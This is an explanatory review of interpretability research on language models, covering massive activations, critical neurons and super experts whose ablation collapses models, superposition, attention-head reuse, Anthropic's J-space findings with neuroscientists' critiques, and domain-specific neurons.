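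### Massive activations and attention sinks

Researchers noticed the enormous values before anyone traced them to single weights. In 2024 Sun and colleagues described "massive activations", a few values in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times as large as the rest and that appear in the same places for every input. They interpreted these values as bias terms, constants that the network adds regardless of the prompt. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues described "attention sinks", one or a few tokens, typically the first, that receive most of the attention from many attention heads even when they have no particular meaning.

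A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must sum to one. When earlier tokens contain nothing useful for the head, the weight must still go somewhere, and it does little harm on a token that contributes little to the head's output.

In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) report that unusually large weights in a down projection create a massive activation at the first token. The residual stream carries this activation to later layers, where it causes attention heads to attend to that token.

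Normalisation helps to explain how one huge value can have this effect. Suppose the stream at the first token is (1000, 3, 4). Dividing it by its length, which is almost exactly 1,000, gives about (1, 0.003, 0.004). The prompt's contribution to the two ordinary dimensions almost disappears, so later heads compute nearly the same key for this position every time and can learn to use it as a sink. Removing the massive activation leaves (0, 3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0, 0.6, 0.8). The later layers then receive off-distribution activations, with no signal in the first dimension and values 200 times larger than usual in the other two.

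### Critical neurons in 21 models

In many models, the output collapses only after several parts are removed. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest sets of neurons whose removal causes this collapse (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ICLR 2026).

They first ranked the neurons. They ran a 30-token passage through each model, then ran it another 100 times with strong random noise added to the token embeddings. A neuron's score was the average size of the change in its activation:

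Imp(s) = average of | a(s; x) − a(s; x + 5ε) | over the 100 noisy runs

Here a(s; x) is the activation of neuron s on the embedded passage x, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then zeroed the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This greedy procedure avoids testing every possible subset, but it may miss a smaller set that has the same effect.

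The number of neurons required ranged from 3 to 45, and 15 of the 21 models needed ten or fewer. The number did not obviously depend on model size, since the smallest and largest models both needed three.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
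| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The outcomes that Qin and colleagues call collapse vary greatly in severity. Gemma-7B gives almost no probability to the correct tokens and high probability to wrong ones. Qwen2.5-32B only just passes the tenfold threshold, and when Qin and colleagues raised the threshold to a hundredfold, zeroing 1,000 of its neurons did not reach it.

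According to the abstract, perplexity rises by up to 20 orders of magnitude in a model with 72 billion parameters. In the results, that rise occurs in Gemma-7B, and the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B rises about 2,200-fold, a little over three orders of magnitude.

The abstract's figure of "over 1.1 billion neurons" for the larger model is also doubtful. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with roughly 30,000 MLP neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total. Even counting every output of every weight matrix in those layers gives about 7 million. The 1.1 billion may include each neuron many times, for instance once per token position. Qin and colleagues' conference slides describe the critical neurons as about 10⁻⁸ of the model's parameters, but three neurons out of 72 billion parameters would be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

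Most of the critical neurons are in the down projection, so they are presumably outputs of that matrix rather than MLP neurons in the usual sense. Each output is what one layer's MLP adds to one dimension of the residual stream, so zeroing it removes any super activation the layer would have created in that dimension. The ranking also favours neurons with very large activations, because it uses the absolute change in a neuron's activation rather than the change relative to its normal size. Zeroing the critical neurons and removing the super weights may therefore eliminate the same super activations.

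Qin and colleagues illustrate the collapse by asking DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B "What is the capital of France?" With one critical neuron zeroed, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.738. Zeroing a second lowers the probability to 0.457, with "Paris" still the top choice. Zeroing the third as well lowers it to 0.000005, and 30,697 tokens rank higher.

Qin and colleagues also zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, whose normal perplexity is 17.9. Perplexity stayed below 18.5 with any one of the four zeroed and below 25 with any three zeroed, but rose to about 1.6 million with all four zeroed. These results look more like redundancy than mutual dependence, since any one of the four is enough to keep the model working. Qin and colleagues conclude instead that the four form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but in that case losing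 one should disable the rest.

In the three largest models tested on tasks, zeroing the critical neurons reduced scores to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following. These scores show that the models could no longer produce usable answers, but not that they had lost each ability. Guessing on the four-option science questions would have scored about 25%, and a model scores zero only if it never gives the correct option. For several benchmarks, Qin and colleagues marked incoherent answers as failures before assessing their content.

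### Models that also process images

Researchers can damage perception and language separately in a vision-language model, which consists of a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector that turns the encoder's output into input for the language model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, had two such models describe pictures of ten kinds of object while zeroing more and more of the models' neurons. They measured perplexity and the CLIP score, which rates how well a text matches an image.

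Zeroing four outputs of the language model's down projections was enough to break LLaVA-1.5-7b. The four were the same for every kind of object, with two in an early layer and two near the end. Perplexity rose from between 2 and 3.3 to more than 10,000, and the model also collapsed on prompts without an image. Zeroing four random neurons had a negligible effect.

Lu and colleagues had to zero 17–30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the pictures. Perplexity rose less than fivefold, and the model kept writing fluently about things that were not in them. Damage to the vision encoder thus impairs the match with the image but largely spares fluency, whereas damage to the language model destroys both. This one-way dissociation suggests that the descriptions depend on the language model for more than their wording, which is to be expected because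 the language model writes them.

To break the other model, InstructBLIP, Lu and colleagues had to zero between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection outputs, depending on the object, which is many more than for LLaVA. The difference may be due more to how they ranked the neurons than to InstructBLIP itself. For LLaVA they used only the size of the activation, while for InstructBLIP they multiplied it by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the neuron would affect the loss. Qin and colleagues had found that ranking by gradient misses the critical neurons. InstructBLIP's language model is also a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, which zeroing a single weight can ruin, and fine-tuning did not move the super weights in the models that Yu and colleagues checked. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not necessarily find the smallest set of neurons.

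### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models replace the single MLP in each layer with several smaller ones, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, so most of the weights are unused for any one token. A mixture-of-experts model might therefore seem less dependent on any single part.

Su and colleagues found what they call super experts in every mixture-of-experts model they examined. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and three of them, in consecutive early layers, build up its massive activations. Removing these three eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by around 90% in most layers. The effect on test scores depended heavily on the task.

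| Test | Task | Intact | Without the three super experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Rank given answers | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| MMLU | Rank given answers | 77.8% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K | Write a short solution | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| MATH-500 | Reason at length, then answer | 88.0% | 1.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Reason at length, then answer | 80.0% | 0% |

When Su and colleagues removed three random experts, the average score barely changed, even if those experts came from the same layers as the super experts.

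DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, shows the contrast more clearly. Removing 10 super experts, out of 15,677 experts in total, raised its perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell from 0.30 to 0.19. That change alone suggests fairly mild damage, but the model's average score on five difficult reasoning and coding tests dropped from 75.6% to 1.8%. The model predicts each token from correct preceding text when researchers measure perplexity, but it has to continue from its own output when it solves a problem, so mistakes can build up. On MATH-500, the damaged model gave answers that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

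In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a Ceramic AI blog post, Wesel (2025) used an adapted version of Yu and colleagues' method to look for super weights, single weights that can break a model, in several mixture-of-experts models. He found candidates in all of them, but only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text when he zeroed them. Its three super weights were inside the three super experts, one in each. Wesel suggests that training usually spreads the work across experts, and that Qwen3's training allowed them to specialise more. He did not test this explanation. He also notes that large spikes remained in some models after he had run out of candidates, so their source may lie outside the down projection.

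Other research gives only limited support to the idea that newer models are more robust. DeepSeek-R1 may have no single weight whose loss breaks it, but losing fewer than one in a thousand of its experts makes it useless for long reasoning. Subramanian and colleagues report that zeroing supposed super weights had no effect in five further models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. But they chose these weights by size, and the Llama-7B results had already shown that size is a poor predictor of which weights matter. Qin and colleagues broke Qwen2.5-1.5B by disabling 11 neurons, and the fine-tuned versions of the two Llama models by disabling four in each. Zeroing a weight requires access to it, so all these studies used open models, which date from 2023 to 2025. The studies don't show how the leading closed models of 2026 would respond.

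### Stored abilities or a workable range

Most of the evidence suggests that these weights and neurons keep activations in a range where the rest of the network can work, rather than holding something that every ability uses.

The super activation has the same size and position for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular prompt. Zeroing it breaks the model's abilities because the later layers were trained with that constant in place.

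Qin and colleagues compared zeroing the seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B with reversing the sign of their activations. Perplexity rose from 5.54 to 3.9 million when they zeroed the neurons, but to only 25.8 when they reversed the signs. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it rose from 7.97 to about 22,000 with the neurons at zero and to 126 with the signs reversed. Halving the activations did little harm in either model. These results also suggest that the neurons don't carry content, because reversing content should be at least as harmful as deleting it. The normalisation example shows why reversal may do less harm. A stream of (−1000, 3, 4) has the same length as (1000, 3, 4), so the ordinary dimensions are still tiny after normalisation, and only the sign of the spike is wrong.

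Some knowledge also survives the damage. Qwen3 still scores 76% on ARC-Easy without its super experts, so they probably don't contain the facts that the questions ask about. Wesel likewise found that Qwen3 stayed above chance on multiple-choice questions after losing its super weights, although its written answers were nonsense.

Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 weights in OLMo-1B that they ranked highest as super weights, holding all others fixed. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, which is no better than guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same down projections instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though this control was a single run. They compare super weights to amplifiers with a fixed setting, to which the rest of the network has adapted. The failure shows that these weights are a bad place to add knowledge, but they may still hold some.

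Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This result rules out rounding errors as the cause, but the network could still depend on a very large value. They also removed the normalisation step from one layer at a time, and the collapse still occurred. But the other layers still normalised their inputs, so this is weak evidence that normalisation plays no part.

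The role of attention sinks is less certain. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, the sinks and the test scores declined together, but this doesn't show that one decline caused the other. A more direct test would be to restore the heads' usual attention to the first token without restoring the super experts, and see whether the model can solve problems again.

In Llama-7B, restoring the super activation after removing the super weight repaired less than half the damage. This is the main evidence that a workable range is not the whole explanation, because the repair should have been nearly complete if the weight mattered only for creating that activation. The weight also affects dimension 3,968 at every other token position, where its contribution is smaller and can vary with the prompt. Some of the remaining damage may come from losing those contributions.

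## Mechanisms that many tasks share

Super weights and critical neurons affect every task. When an ablation impairs several tasks but spares others, two causes are each more likely than activations outside their workable range. One is component reuse, in which the tasks share a general operation, as with the microprocessor's adder. The other is superposition, in which the network stores information for unrelated tasks in the same place because it has more to represent than it has dimensions.

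### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network has more features than dimensions, some features must overlap.

Take a network that fits three features into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

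f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later components can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. If only f₁ is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The overlap is harmless if later neurons ignore negative readings. But if f₂ and f₃ are both present at strength 1, the activation is (−1, 0), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

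Now suppose a researcher ablates one of the two axes by setting that coordinate to zero.

| Feature present | Its reading when intact | First axis removed | Second axis removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, but f₃ also reads 0.25 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, but f₂ also reads 0.25 |

Removing the first axis erases f₁ and weakens the other two features by a quarter. Removing the second leaves f₁ untouched but makes f₂ and f₃ indistinguishable. If arithmetic used f₂ and factual recall used f₃, both abilities would suffer. In a component-by-task matrix, they would then appear to share an operation, even though they share only an axis.

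Projecting out a feature's own direction is cleaner but doesn't fully avoid the problem, because any other feature keeps only 1 − c² of its reading, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example, c is −0.5, so f₁ loses a quarter of its reading when f₂ is removed. In a stream with 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, and the loss is negligible. But features with related meanings may overlap much more, and the losses add up when researchers remove many directions at once.

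Reuse and superposition can produce the same deficits. Telling them apart requires finding out whether the component does the same thing in each task, as a reused component does.

### Heads that copy and heads that encode a task

Induction heads are the best-known case of reuse. These attention heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story mentions "Ada Lindqvist" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lindqvist".

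This takes two heads in different layers. For simplicity, we treat each name as one token. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to the stream at every position, so the stream at "Lindqvist" includes the information that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the later head, called the induction head, has a query that matches the key at "Lindqvist". It attends to that position and copies "Lindqvist" into the stream at the current position, which raises the logit for "Lindqvist". The operation works for almost any token, so it is useful for names, quotations, variable names in code and much else.

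Induction heads also seem useful for in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the prompt without changing the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced this advantage. The evidence for large models was correlational, in that the advantage appeared at the same stage of training as the induction heads.

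Copying can't explain every case. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late", which isn't in the prompt. Function-vector heads seem better suited to such cases. Their output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, here something like "give the opposite", and later layers apply it to the new word. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert the average into a prompt whose example answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. If this makes the right answer more likely, the head is a function-vector head.

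Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy on tasks with a few examples in the prompt much more than ablating induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Some heads qualify as both, so part of the damage researchers had attributed to losing induction heads may come from losing function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training.

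The 2022 claim now looks too broad. Its causal evidence came from small models and from a measure that rises with any use of earlier text, including plain repetition. Induction heads may still matter a great deal for using earlier text in this broad sense, but ablating them probably would not stop a large model from learning from examples.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the heads that GPT-2 medium uses for two tasks. One was indirect object identification, and the other gave the model a list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. About 78% of the heads involved in the two tasks were the same. The model's accuracy on the colour task was only 49.6%, partly because some of the shared heads behaved differently than they did in indirect object identification. When the researchers adjusted four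 heads to behave as they did in that task, accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7%. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap itself, because the adjustment would not be expected to help if the tasks shared those heads only through superposition. Both tasks involve choosing one of several words in the prompt, so less similar tasks may well share fewer heads.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

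Tasks can also share a set of directions in the residual stream that many heads and neurons use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set, called the J-space, in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The researchers find it with a method called the Jacobian lens.

The lens estimates which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if the stream at some layer changed slightly. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the rate at which each output of a function changes with each input. Here the input is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final layer's stream at the same or a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

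J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

They then apply it to an activation h in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J_ℓ h ) )

W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. A concept affects the output of any single prompt in ways peculiar to that prompt, and averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency to say the word. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

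Each row of W·J_ℓ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction in the stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors overlap, and combinations of them can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. This set is a collection of many small regions rather than a subspace. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance of the activations, and its contents are meaningful only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

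To test whether different tasks use the same vector, the researchers replaced one concept's vector with another's and left the rest of the stream unchanged. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of the 48 on numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words don't capture how the model represents those numbers.

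The network's weights are also tuned to these directions. In the middle layers, an MLP responds up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction of the same length. Some attention heads specialise in carrying J-space content from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of these heads and, as a control, equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. Zeroing the specialised heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the control. But when the researchers inserted a concept into the stream and asked the model what it had noticed, zeroing these heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%. Zeroing the random heads did not lower that rate.

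### What fails without the J-space

Projecting out every J-lens vector would delete the whole stream, so Gurnee and colleagues suppress the J-space selectively. At each position, and in each layer of a chosen band, they find the ten most active J-lens vectors and remove the stream's projection onto them. They spare the vectors of the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, since the model might otherwise fail only because it could not output its answer. Light, medium and heavy suppression differ in how many layers the band includes.

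Heavy suppression cut accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less. When a prediction did change, the model often lost something it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and predicted a more generic continuation.

Gurnee and colleagues then ran fourteen tests, with the smaller model Haiku 4.5, left intact, as a reference.

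| Test | What the model has to do | Result of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among given answers to knowledge questions | Little or no loss |
| Odd one out | Pick the item that doesn't belong | Little or no loss |
| SQuAD | Find the answer in a passage | Little or no loss |
| Sentiment | Classify a text's attitude | Little or no loss |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Little or no loss |
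| Two-step questions | Infer an unstated fact and use it | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogies | Complete an analogy | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text with shifted letters | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Answer quiz questions without options | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarisation | Condense a text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Translate a text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
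| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K, answer only | Solve a word problem without written steps | Less robust than with written steps |
| GSM8K, with steps | Solve the same problems in writing | Much more robust than answer only |

They conclude that models use the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for practised or "automatic" processing. The difference between the two GSM8K tests is consistent with this conclusion, since a model that writes down an intermediate result no longer has to keep it in its internal state.

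The results for factual recall are less clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The MMLU result supports this, but TriviaQA, which is largely a test of recall, is among the failures. Unlike TriviaQA, MMLU provides the possible answers. In all five tests that survive, the model selects from something it is given or applies one of a few labels. Removing Qwen3's super experts also hurt written answers much more than ranked ones, so answer format may explain some of the pattern in the table. The exemption for likely next tokens may not help much with longer answers, because a word that the model plans to write several tokens later is not a likely next token yet, and suppression can delete it.

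But other experiments show that format can't be the whole explanation. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages and swapped the J-lens vector of each passage's language for that of another language. With "French" in place of "Spanish", the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. All of these answers are written text that depends on the passage's language, but only some of them changed.

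Something similar happened when the model had to keep track of the length of a line. While the model continued a text and broke its lines at the right width, the count did not appear in the lens, and altering the vectors for the count did not change where the lines broke. When the model was asked how long the line was, the count appeared, and the same alteration changed the answer from 46 to 65. One task can therefore depend on a component for information that another task gets from elsewhere.

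Any large disturbance might harm difficult tasks first, so the controls matter. Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed random directions as a control, but a random direction contains on average only about 1/d of the stream's squared length. Removing such directions is therefore a much milder intervention unless the experimenter scales up the change. They matched the size of the disturbance in another experiment, in which the model described its own stream of consciousness. Suppressing the J-space made the descriptions flat and mechanical, while equally large disturbances in other directions left the use of experiential language near its normal rate. The same flattening occurred when the model described another person's experience, so it is not specific to self-description.

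As a further control on the two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of each unstated fact without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10–15% of the representation's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space contents at their normal values, the answer changed as predicted in only 6%. The remainder evidently had most of its effect by altering the J-space later in the computation.

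The fourteen tests show only a single dissociation, because no other ablation in the set impairs classification and spares reasoning. One smaller experiment comes closer to a double dissociation. The model read 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either the implied country or any other country. Removing the vector for "France" in the early part of the J-space's range left naming intact but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when instructed to name a different country. Removing the same vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, so it harmed naming but not avoidance. A vector can evidently serve different purposes at different depths, and suppressing it across a wide band of layers would not reveal this.

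### Objections from neuroscience

Gurnee and colleagues modelled their tests on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain's many specialised processors work in parallel and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but think the resemblance to a global workspace is incomplete. Anthropic's team added several experiments in response to their comments on drafts.

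Dehaene and Naccache's main experimental objection concerned ignition, the sudden jump in activity in the brain's workspace when a strengthening stimulus crosses a threshold. They saw no evidence of this in the first draft, and suggested showing a model images of increasing contrast. Gurnee and colleagues instead blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the stream moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This only partly answers the objection, because it shows competition between two clear concepts rather than the sudden detection of a faint one. The rest of the stream also switches almost as sharply as the J-space, so the effect isn't unique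 to the supposed workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache thought a capacity of about 25 concepts was too high, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The added experiments suggest that many of the 25 vectors describe the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of them at a time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list was of animals, the lens soon showed nearly all of them, including ones the model had not read yet. Tasks also interfered with each other somewhat. When the model copied a sentence while working out 3² − 2 internally, the answer was among its top J-space contents in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to think about something else. Dehaene and Naccache accept that capacity is limited, but are not yet convinced that the limits resemble human ones.

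Another difference is that the theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections across the brain, which a lesion could in principle remove. Claude has no such units, because J-lens vectors run through the same neurons as everything else. Ablating neurons would therefore damage other features too, as in the two-dimensional example, and the suppression method has to choose directions again at every position. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously.

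Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the brain's workspace sustains itself through feedback loops, whereas a transformer's forward pass runs in one direction. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can substitute for a loop for a limited number of steps, and that a model can continue for longer by writing tokens and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache grant that both points reduce the difference. They still object that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and so probably no continuous sense of self. Anthropic's team does not claim to have found the brain's full architecture in the model. It also takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and the deficits from suppression don't depend on the answer.

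One test the neuroscientists proposed has given preliminary results. The model learns sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report that suppressing the J-space impaired completion across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. This would be consistent with the J-space helping to keep information available, although the model could also retrieve the first word through attention.

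Most of the evidence comes from models whose weights only Anthropic can alter, but Anthropic has released its code and prompts so that others can apply the lens to open models. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His replication appears in a collection of invited comments, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is uncertain how far the results extend to smaller models. In Haiku 4.5, suppression made the model's descriptions of experience incoherent before it changed their tone, so the boundary between what depends on the J-space and what doesn't may be less clear there.

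## Neurons that serve one family of tasks

The human brain has largely separate networks for language, for formal reasoning such as mathematics and code, for reasoning about other people's minds, and for predicting how physical objects behave. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in language models. They found neurons whose ablation impairs tasks in one of these domains and largely spares the other three. By contrast, losing a super weight or a set of critical neurons impairs all of a model's abilities.

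### Finding the neurons

The study used 46 tasks, each made up of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem with one difference that changes the correct answer. For instance, one pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Another is "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition", each followed by a question about how Ali feels. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Han and colleagues kept a task for a model only if it got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

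These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, so patching them one at a time would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once, from the activations on the two versions and one set of gradients. The score of neuron i is

score(i) = (z_i − z_i*) · ∂m/∂z_i

Here z_i is the neuron's activation on the original problem and z_i* is its activation on the alternative. The margin m is the logit of the original problem's correct answer minus the logit of the alternative's. The gradient ∂m/∂z_i is the rate at which the margin changes with the neuron's activation, so the product is a linear estimate of how much the neuron's response to the changed detail contributes to the answer.

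Suppose the original is "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and the alternative is "The key on the table", which requires "is". Three invented neurons might score as follows.

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to plural subjects and affects the verb | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Responds to plural subjects but doesn't affect the verb | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
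| Affects the verb but is equally active on both versions | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last token of the prompt and summed them over all pairs in a task. They then selected the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons, which came to 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task.

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain, which means they share about 23% of their selected neurons, and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which share about 6%. When a clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains (an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance).

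### Damage within and across domains

Han and colleagues also ablated the neurons to test whether they matter, since overlap alone doesn't show this. While the model worked on one task, they gave the neurons selected for a different task the values they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

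| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

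Neurons from other domains are a stricter control than random neurons, because every set is the same size and was important for some task. Language tasks also lost only 0.4 points when the neurons came from other domains, so language and reasoning form a double dissociation. Cross-domain losses were smaller in all six models. The social result is weaker, since its within-domain and cross-domain losses did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

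The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If each domain counts equally, the average is 19.1. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and several pose the same kind of problem once in digits and once in words. Some of the within-domain damage is therefore to a single ability that the researchers tested several times.

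Tasks in the same domain also have similarly worded prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks share one template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues checked whether this similarity could explain the clusters. The best of their four similarity measures, based on sentence embeddings, only partly recovered the domains (a Rand index of 0.39). With that measure held constant, two tasks from the same domain still overlapped more than two from different domains, by 0.14 standard deviations. With the cruder measures held constant, the difference was 0.38 to 0.47. Similar wording therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, though a measure that captured meaning better might explain more of it.

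Another control used GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but gets both versions right in fewer than 10% of the pairs in each reasoning domain. It usually gives the same answer to both. In GPT-2, the overlap analysis separated language from reasoning but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the four-way division depends on a model's ability to do the tasks and is not built into the prompts. This is reasonable, though GPT-2 is a limited control. The top 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37 neurons, which makes the overlaps noisy, and it differs from the other models in much more than reasoning ability. The supplement describes GPT-2's effect as "an order of magnitude weaker" than in any large model, but the reported effect sizes are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others.

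Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, provide some evidence that the selected neurons do more than promote a certain type of answer, such as numbers. They studied five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and selected connections between components instead of neurons. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and calculating "two times one plus three" depended on similar connections, although one answer is a digit and the other a word. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it depended on different connections. Arithmetic and language were largely separate in these models as well, even when both tasks required working out the structure of an expression or a sentence.

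### What the contrast leaves out

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation as the brain. The selection method limits this inference, because attribution patching on minimal pairs finds the neurons that account for the difference between two problems and tends to miss those that both problems need equally. The third neuron in the example has a strong effect on the verb, and by the same straight-line estimate, setting it to zero would change the margin by 25 logits. But its score is 0 because it is equally active on both versions.

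The ablation experiment can't reveal what the selection missed, because its neurons come from the same ranking. Even if the third neuron were among them, ablating it would change nothing, since the experimenters would replace its value of 50 with the same value.

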